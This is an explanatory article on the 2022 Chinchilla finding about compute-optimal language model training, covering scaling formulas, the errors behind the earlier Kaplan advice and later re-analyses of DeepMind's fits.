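# The 2022 Chinchilla correction to language model training as a one-time efficiency gain

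## What is a compute-optimal language model?

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that the largest language models at the time had too many parameters for the amount of text in their training data. Training a smaller model on more text with the same amount of computation gave a better model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by building such a model, which they named Chinchilla, and the finding is now known by that name too.

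Developers could get the improvement just by dividing an existing compute budget differently, without new hardware or a new kind of network. The argument uses four quantities (parameters, tokens, loss and training compute) and a formula that relates them.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer consists mostly of matrices, or grids of numbers, which multiply the input in one layer after another. These numbers are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The size of a model means its number of parameters, written N. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

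The pieces of text are tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, though the figure varies with the text and the software that splits it. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), for example, held 16.2 billion words in 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. D is the number of tokens in a training run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The 2022 result changed the ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N.

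In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts these tokens, and lower is better. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

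Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as interchangeable in arguing that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity.

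A loss figure can only be usefully compared with another for the same text, split into tokens in the same way. It also describes only the raw pretrained model. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and good behaviour, and pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 scaling paper and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI keeps a record of pretraining loss for its own models. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the published part covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's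 code held out for the purpose.

### Counting training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. For a transformer, C is easy to estimate from N and D alone.

Start with the forward pass, in which the model turns input text into probabilities. Each parameter sits in a matrix, and for each token the computer multiplies that parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For every matrix the computer has to calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, and also how it would respond to a change in each incoming number, because the layer before needs that second result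 to work out its own changes. Each calculation is as large as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, goes through this derivation matrix by matrix. Two and four make six, and so

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take ten years to complete them.

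The rule leaves out the attention step, where a transformer compares each token with other tokens in the passage, because these comparisons take operations without using any parameters. They matter little for short passages. How To Scale Your Model estimates that they equal the rest of the computation only when the passage's length in tokens is eight times the network's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. For a width of about 8,000, that means a passage of roughly 64,000 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate, so the rule is accurate enough for comparing ways to use a fixed amount of computation.

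Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass, so a model with N parameters uses about 2 × N operations per token. A smaller model therefore needs less computation per token every time someone uses it, however many tokens it was trained on.

Both estimates assume a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component picks a few of many alternative blocks of parameters for each token. For these models, N in both formulas has to be the number of active parameters, those used for any one token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

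### Why a fixed budget has a best model size

A developer usually knows beforehand how many chips it will have and for how many weeks. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the largest models can typically be trained only once. Fixing the compute C also fixes the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, so a larger model must be trained on less text. OpenAI could have trained any of these models with GPT-3's compute budget.

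| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 3 trillion | 171 |
| 35 billion | 1.5 trillion | 43 |
| 70 billion | 750 billion | 11 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 700 billion | 75 billion | 0.11 |

All five take the same amount of compute to train, but they would not perform equally well. A very small model has too few parameters to capture the patterns in trillions of tokens, so most of the later text improves it little. A very large model has enough parameters, but the compute budget runs out long before they are well trained. The loss is lowest somewhere in between. Plotting loss against model size for a fixed amount of compute gives a U-shaped curve, and Hoffmann and colleagues found one at each of the nine budgets they tried. The model at the lowest point of the curve is the compute-optimal model for that budget.

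A compute-optimal language model has the lowest pretraining loss achievable with its training compute. This definition does not account for the cost of running the model after training, so a developer who expects heavy use may have good reason to choose a different one.

The shape of the valley follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

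Here L is the final loss. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and it corresponds to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, the amount by which the best possible transformer with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, the further shortfall that arises because the actual model has trained on only D tokens, in a limited number of steps, and has not reached the best that N parameters allow. A and B set how large the penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Theory gives some guidance on the form of the expression, but the values of the constants have to come from experiments.

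The two penalties are separate, so adding parameters shrinks the first but leaves the second unchanged. If a developer keeps the training text at 300 billion tokens and makes the model ever larger, the loss falls toward a minimum of E plus the training penalty for 300 billion tokens.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both exponents are one third, so that halving the size penalty takes eight times as many parameters and halving the training penalty takes eight times as many tokens. Suppose also that each penalty is 0.10 at the best split, which puts the loss 0.20 above E. Making the model eight times larger and cutting the text to an eighth uses the same compute, but the size penalty falls to 0.05 and the training penalty rises to 0.20, for a total of 0.25. A model eight times too small gives the same total. A model only twice too large gives about 0.205, so a developer can miss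 the best size by a factor of two with little increase in loss, but the loss rises faster as the miss grows.

The same formula shows how the best size should move as budgets grow. At the floor of the valley, one percent more parameters lowers the size penalty by exactly as much as the matching one percent less text raises the training penalty. Working this through with C = 6ND gives

N_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β)),

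where the symbol ∝ means "grows in proportion to". If the two exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute, and a budget a hundred times larger calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. If the training penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty (β greater than α), more of the extra compute should go into parameters. Advice on how large to make a model therefore rests on measured exponents, usually measured on small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. An error in them does little harm near the scale of the experiments, but it grows each time a developer multiplies the budget.

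### Measuring an improvement in units of compute

A better split of the compute budget lowers the loss, but the importance of a drop from 0.25 to 0.20 above the minimum is hard to judge. Researchers therefore express the improvement from a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes this gain as a common measure for techniques that otherwise have little in common.

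Suppose an old training method needs 600 units of compute to reach a given loss and a new one needs 200. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, which is three. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a 200-unit run with the new method has an effective compute of 600 units. The developer can reach the same loss with less compute, or use all 600 units with the new method to train a model that the old one would have needed 1,800 units to match. The research organisation Epoch AI draws this gain as a leftward shift of the whole curve on a graph of capability against training compute.

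That last step assumed that the gain is still three at the larger budget, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C divided by f(C), where f may be close to one for small runs and much larger for big ones. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and it makes the new curve steeper than the old one as well as further left. The paper's definition of an algorithm includes how a budget is divided between parameters and data, so the Chinchilla correction has a compute-equivalent gain, which the paper classes as scale-dependent. Any figure for effective compute thus needs a stated older method, scale and performance measure. The measure matters because a change that gives a threefold gain on pretraining loss could give a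 larger or smaller one on an exam-style test.

### One-time gains and continuing rates

How much a threefold efficiency gain affects the pace of AI depends on what comes after it. If a developer adopts the new method and nothing else changes, every later training run is three times as efficient as it would have been, but efficiency does not keep rising, because the developer cannot adopt the same method twice.

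*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that pace, efficiency gains compound to a factor of 2.8 after one year, 8 after two and 64 after four. A one-time threefold gain is worth about thirteen months of such progress. The rate is quite uncertain. The available estimates, collected in an Epoch AI newsletter, have error bars stretching from 1.1 to 300 times per year. The newsletter's author gave a best guess of about 10 times per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

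A one-time gain and a continuing rate of progress are less distinct in practice than in theory. A continuing rate is presumably made up of many successive one-time gains, and researchers disagree about whether a few large gains or many small ones account for most of the progress. Gains that grow with scale make the distinction even less clear. Suppose every developer switches to a new method in the same year, its advantage over the old one grows with the size of the training run, and budgets then rise every year. Anyone who compares the new models with the old method will find that efficiency improves every year, although nobody has invented anything since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of progress over the same years can be zero when measured against the new method.

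## Why were models before 2022 too large for their training data?

Before 2022, developers followed published advice to build very large models. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model. Several details of these otherwise careful experiments distorted the results for small models. Developers then applied the conclusion to models more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

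### The advice of 2020

The OpenAI team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. With enough text and training, each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 percent. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Training a large model and stopping early therefore took the least compute to reach that loss. The team estimated that stopping when the loss was still 10 percent above its eventual level took 65 percent less compute than the usual practice of continuing until it was within about 2 percent. The model had to be 2.7 times larger, but it needed 7.7 times fewer updates.

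For the best use of a compute budget they found

N_opt ∝ C^0.73 and D_opt ∝ C^0.27.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted this rule to mean that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. Researchers now call this advice Kaplan scaling.

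### What developers built

Hoffmann and colleagues collected the figures for five of the largest dense models of the next two years.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
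| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Four of the five developers trained their models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Megatron-Turing NLG, described in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022), had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but slightly less training text.

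Google had far more text than it used, so a shortage of text does not explain its choice. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a corpus of 2.81 trillion tokens, nearly seventeen times the figure in the table. Google trained the model for 57.7 days on 1,024 chips. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed less than a third of the operations needed for one pass through the corpus in that time.

None of these developers applied the 2020 formula exactly. It gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget and about 650 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG's, and both models were smaller than the formula's figure. But when compute rose by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, parameters rose by a factor of 3 and tokens fell by a tenth, whereas the formula would have raised parameters by a factor of 2.1 and tokens by a factor of 1.3. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the use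 of 300 billion tokens both to the 2020 advice and to developers copying GPT-3's training setup. Gundlach and colleagues caution that it is unclear which scaling recipe was used for many models. The formula probably encouraged developers to favour size, but they seem to have chosen the number of tokens more out of habit.

### How an exponent can come out too high

When the best model size is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points form a roughly straight line whose slope is the exponent. If an experiment underestimates the best size at small budgets but gets it about right at large ones, the line will be too steep, and extending it to much larger budgets will give a model size that is too large. The faults that researchers have since proposed in the OpenAI study would all make the line steeper.

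Several of them concern the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step, after each batch of text. Developers usually follow a schedule that raises the rate from near zero during a warm-up, which keeps early training stable, and then lowers it gradually during a decay. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with 3,000 steps of warm-up and a decay that reached zero after 250,000 steps. At about half a million tokens per step, the warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens and the whole schedule 131 billion.

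Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the way earlier experiments lowered the learning rate contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text. A researcher can estimate how good a model is after 10 billion tokens from its loss partway through a 131-billion-token run, but the learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than if the decay had ended at 10 billion tokens. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have. In DeepMind's tests, a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the training run clearly harmed the final result.

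Kaplan and colleagues had tested a range of learning rate schedules and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant". But they used a model with 3 million parameters and compared the results of complete runs, so their test could not show what happens when researchers take measurements from unfinished runs.

DeepMind also argued that the models in OpenAI's experiments were too small. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million and the largest had 16 billion. The relationship also curves slightly in DeepMind's data, so a line fitted to the smallest runs gives a different forecast from one fitted to the largest.

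### Uncounted parameters

Two years later, researchers reexamined how OpenAI had counted parameters. A transformer uses an embedding matrix to turn each input token into a list of numbers. In its last layer, a matrix of the same size (often the same matrix) turns the network's output into a score for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters in both matrices out of N because the results for networks of different depths then fell on a single trend. This omission hardly matters in a model with many billions of parameters, but in a tiny model these matrices can contain nearly all the parameters.

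Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out how this affects the exponent. In a simplified version of their argument, a network's width and depth increase together. The number of parameters OpenAI counted, N, then grows as the cube of the width, because the size of each layer grows as the square and the number of layers grows too. The vocabulary matrix grows only in proportion to the width. In a very small model, that matrix makes up almost all of the total parameter count, T, so T grows in proportion to the width and N grows as T³.

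Now assume that Chinchilla scaling is correct, so that the best number of tokens D grows in proportion to T. The counted compute is 6 × N × D, which grows as T³ × T, or T⁴. So

N ∝ T³ = (T⁴)^(3/4) ∝ C^0.75.

A researcher who leaves the vocabulary out of the parameter count will measure an exponent of about 0.75 on very small models, although the true exponent is 0.5. On very large models, the two ways of counting agree and the measured exponent is 0.5. The transition comes at around 10 million counted parameters, where the vocabulary makes up half of the model.

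Pearce and Song tested this effect across OpenAI's full range of model sizes. They used DeepMind's fitted loss formula to generate training curves for 20 imaginary models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left vocabulary parameters out of both these counts and the analysis. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with constants from a later re-analysis, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

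They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. The decay schedule mattered much less. Using six decay lengths per model instead of one, as DeepMind had recommended, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a decrease.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) repeated the Chinchilla analysis with different parameter counts and found that the choice of count made little difference. This would be expected if uncounted parameters matter only in small models, because DeepMind's models were larger.

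### Correcting the 2020 study step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the OpenAI result more directly, by training models. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, two datasets and more than 900 training runs, at roughly OpenAI's original scale of compute. They started with OpenAI's choices and changed them in stages. Each exponent below describes how fast the best model size grows with compute.

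| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also corrected | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

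The first row is well above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew their batches were too large for small models, so they applied a theoretical adjustment, which gave the 0.73 they published.

Counting the last layer made the largest difference. Leaving it out reduces the parameter count of the smallest model in the study from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but reduces the largest model's count by only 8 percent.

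The warm-up was a separate problem because it took 1.6 billion tokens, and the best number of training tokens for many small models was close to or below that. To do well, these models had to keep training until the warm-up was over, which used tokens they would not otherwise have needed. With somewhat larger compute budgets, training already lasted past the warm-up, so the best number of tokens hardly rose and nearly all the extra compute seemed best used to make the model larger. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

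Batch size had a similar effect. With half a million tokens in every batch, a small model trained on its optimal number of tokens took only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. For each model size, the researchers tuned the batch size, the learning rate, and a setting that controls how much the optimizer smooths out noise between steps. This brought the exponent to about 0.5.

These experiments count against DeepMind's explanation. At OpenAI's scale, the optimal number of training tokens never exceeded 10 billion, and by that point the long schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so all the runs that determined the result had an effectively constant learning rate. Matching the decay to each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.5 without any decay. Decay is still useful in practice because it lowers the loss, and it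 does so more at larger budgets. DeepMind's explanation was partly right if its remarks about the schedule also covered the warm-up, which Porian and colleagues say is possible.

### Where the two explanations differ

Pearce and Song argue that the main cause was the uncounted parameters combined with the small size of the models, and that other causes were minor. But in Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer closed less than half of the gap, and closing most of the rest required changes to warm-up and tuning.

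Some of this disagreement comes from the starting point. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which already included OpenAI's adjustment for batch size, while Porian and colleagues began from the raw 0.88. But they also disagree about what caused the published figure. Porian and colleagues attribute it to the uncounted layer and the long warm-up together, because they got 0.72 when they restored both faults and kept their tuned settings. Pearce and Song attribute it to the counting alone.

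Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence about what happened at OpenAI, since they reproduced the raw result with compute budgets about a thousand times larger than Pearce and Song's. Pearce and Song trained only models with fewer than 5 million parameters, where the vocabulary has an unusually large effect, and their simulation assumes that DeepMind's formula holds for models with under a thousand counted parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys scaling exponents and adopts the explanation with several causes. How much each cause contributed is less certain, because the effect of a correction can depend on which others the researchers have already made.

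### Why did the error last two years?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers two probable reasons the error wasn't found sooner. First, it cost little until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Second, finding it required many large training runs, which were expensive. Byrnes studies AI safety and does not claim expertise in training language models.

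The evidence supports the claim that the error wasted little compute at first. At a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Kaplan scaling and Chinchilla scaling both give an optimal model size of about one billion parameters. At 10²¹ FLOP, they give 4.7 billion and 2.9 billion. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model up to 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 percent more compute, so a developer working at this scale would hardly have noticed the error. But at GPT-3's budget, the optimal sizes are about 310 billion and 50 billion. Gundlach and colleagues find the same divergence, and estimate that switching to Chinchilla scaling gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at 2023 budgets.

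The dates fit less well with a quick discovery. GPT-3, which was far larger than Chinchilla scaling recommends, appeared in 2020, well over a year before the correction. In the meantime, several other developers also trained oversized models at that scale. DeepMind itself made the correction quickly, publishing the Chinchilla paper only three months after *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its December 2021 paper on Gopher.

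Expense is a weaker explanation. DeepMind did spend heavily, training over 400 models, and each of the largest runs in its fixed-budget experiments took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. But Porian and colleagues used about that much compute for their entire project. It is about 1 percent of what GPT-3 took, so OpenAI could have afforded a study of that size in 2020. Porian and colleagues did have the advantage of hindsight, since they knew which exponent they were trying to explain and could build on several years of better training methods.

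Another reason is that the faulty measurements looked sound. When Porian and colleagues copied OpenAI's choices, the points fell almost perfectly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other (1 is a perfect fit). The corrected setup fit no better, with 0.998 and 0.997. Larger models also kept improving. Smith and colleagues reported that Megatron-Turing NLG set records on several language benchmarks. Without a smaller model trained on more text for comparison, developers had little reason to suspect that the same compute could have produced a better model.

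One clue was in the 2020 paper itself, where Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas conflicted at large scale. If the training text grew as slowly as they advised, the lack of data should eventually keep loss from falling faster than about C^−0.03, where C is training compute, yet their compute formula predicted a fall of C^−0.05. They calculated that the formulas would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and that their scaling laws must fail by then. They conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language text. They did not take the conflict as a sign that large models needed more text than they had recommended.

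DeepMind corrected the advice in March 2022 without identifying the main causes of the error. The two papers that identified them appeared in June 2024. By then, developers had been able to use the better ratio for more than two years.

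## What did the Chinchilla experiments find, and has the result held up?

DeepMind corrected the 2020 advice by measuring again on a larger scale. Hoffmann and colleagues trained at least 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They used three methods to estimate the best split of a compute budget between model size and training data. To check the answer, they trained one large model, Chinchilla, which did better than a model four times its size.

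Other researchers later found mistakes in one of the three estimates, and correcting them brought it closer to the other two. The finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate has held up well. The paper's best-known figure, 20 tokens per parameter, is much less certain.

### Three estimates from 400 models

For the envelope estimate, the team trained models of various sizes, up to just over 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run using 16 times as many tokens as the shortest, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak in every run. They then plotted each run's loss against the compute, C, it had used so far. The lowest loss at each amount of compute forms the envelope. The team read off the best model size and number of tokens at 1,500 points along it, and both grew as C^0.50. Every point on the envelope came from the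 last 15 percent of a run, so a run reached the lowest loss for its compute only once its learning rate had nearly finished falling.

The fixed-compute estimate used the U-shaped curves of loss against model size at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. A straight line through the nine best sizes on logarithmic axes gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

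For the formula estimate, they took the final losses from both sets of runs and searched for the five constants that made the loss formula fit best:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The exponents for the best split came out at 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters (80% interval) | Exponent for tokens | Best tokens for 67 billion parameters | Best tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
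|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94 trillion |

All three exponents for parameters are far below Kaplan scaling's 0.73. But the formula estimate implied training on much more text than the other two did, and the gap widened with scale. This mattered because DeepMind planned to test the result at the compute budget of Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. That budget was about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest in the fixed-compute experiments. For that budget, the envelope estimate gave a best size of 67 billion parameters and the formula gave 40 billion. DeepMind chose 70 billion for data and computing efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion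 tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. The 6ND rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the two runs used similar amounts of compute. Both models had 80 layers, but Chinchilla's were half as wide. Both trained on MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code, in slightly different proportions.

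| Evaluation | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

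Chinchilla's lead over Gopher was large on exams, reading and factual questions and small on common sense. On MMLU it did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. In college mathematics, Gopher scored 37 percent and Chinchilla 32 percent, where guessing would give 25. Chinchilla also did worse on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and detecting dark humour. Several of these losses involve mathematics or logic, but they may not reflect a general weakness in those areas, because Chinchilla scored eight points higher than Gopher in high-school mathematics. The much larger Megatron-Turing NLG narrowly beat Chinchilla on PIQA, with 82.0 percent.

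Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution about such comparisons because Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered this overlap less of a concern.

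Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher probably came from changes other than model size and the amount of training data. DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In trials on models with 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the newer optimizer lowered the loss. DeepMind did not retrain Gopher with these changes, so their share of the advantage at full scale is unknown. In a smaller experiment with matching settings, DeepMind trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.7 billion parameters, following Kaplan scaling, and one with 2.8 billion, close to its own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

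Chinchilla's success showed that Gopher was much too large for its compute budget, but not exactly what size would have been best. DeepMind's fitted formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla about 0.05 below Gopher's. With the same compute, it predicts a loss for a 40-billion-parameter model only 0.003 below that of a 70-billion-parameter one. Loss changes so little with model size near the minimum that DeepMind would have needed several more very expensive runs to find the best size. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two large runs.

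### Why the formula gave a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 40-billion figure to their fitting procedure, which gave less weight to runs that the formula matched poorly. Most of those runs were small, so the larger runs, where the best size seemed to grow a little more slowly, had more influence on the fit. This explanation was plausible, but the fit also contained two mistakes.

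In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to reproduce the result. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs. Five had trained on very little text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and had strangely high losses, so the team left them out of the main analysis.

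DeepMind's published confidence interval for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, looked suspiciously narrow. Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a fit by bootstrapping, which involves drawing many random samples from the data, refitting the formula to each and seeing how much the answer varies. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The interval that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained was about 50 times wider.

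One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have summed them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. It also stopped early on each bootstrap sample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and came out almost identical.

The other mistake was that the paper rounded DeepMind's value for the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28. For 100 billion tokens, this small change raises the training penalty by about 13 percent. At Gopher's compute budget, the rounded constants give a best size of 32 billion parameters, while the unrounded ones give 40 billion.

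| | DeepMind's fit, unrounded | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | about 60 | about 18 |

The corrected constants give almost exactly the model DeepMind built. They also largely remove the conflict with the envelope and fixed-compute estimates. Over the range of budgets Besiroglu and colleagues plotted, the old constants imply roughly 70 tokens per parameter and the new ones roughly 20.

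The value of B differs fivefold between the two fits, but differences in β and E can offset this. For a run of 10 billion tokens, the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, E + B/D^β, differs by less than 0.001 between the fits. At a trillion tokens the difference is 0.05, as large as the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Two sets of constants can therefore fit the small experiments almost equally well but give different predictions for large models.

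### Rechecking the 2022 data

The corrected fit still relies on DeepMind's parameter counts, which turned out to be ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues used a standard formula to calculate the parameter counts of 50 models from the layers and widths DeepMind had listed. Their results differed from DeepMind's stated counts for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. Refitting with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

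They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test how large an error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but did not make it rise or fall with compute. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did, because this changes small models proportionally more than large ones. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model, nearly all of the smallest model's total, α fell to 0.20. With β unchanged, that would raise the exponent for parameters to about 0.65, much of the way to Kaplan scaling's 0.73. Leaving out the vocabulary parameters had distorted OpenAI's counts in a similar way.

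Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla scaling. Their tests support this for parameter counts. But every test reused DeepMind's original runs, so none could show whether a different dataset or training method would change the best ratio of training tokens to parameters.

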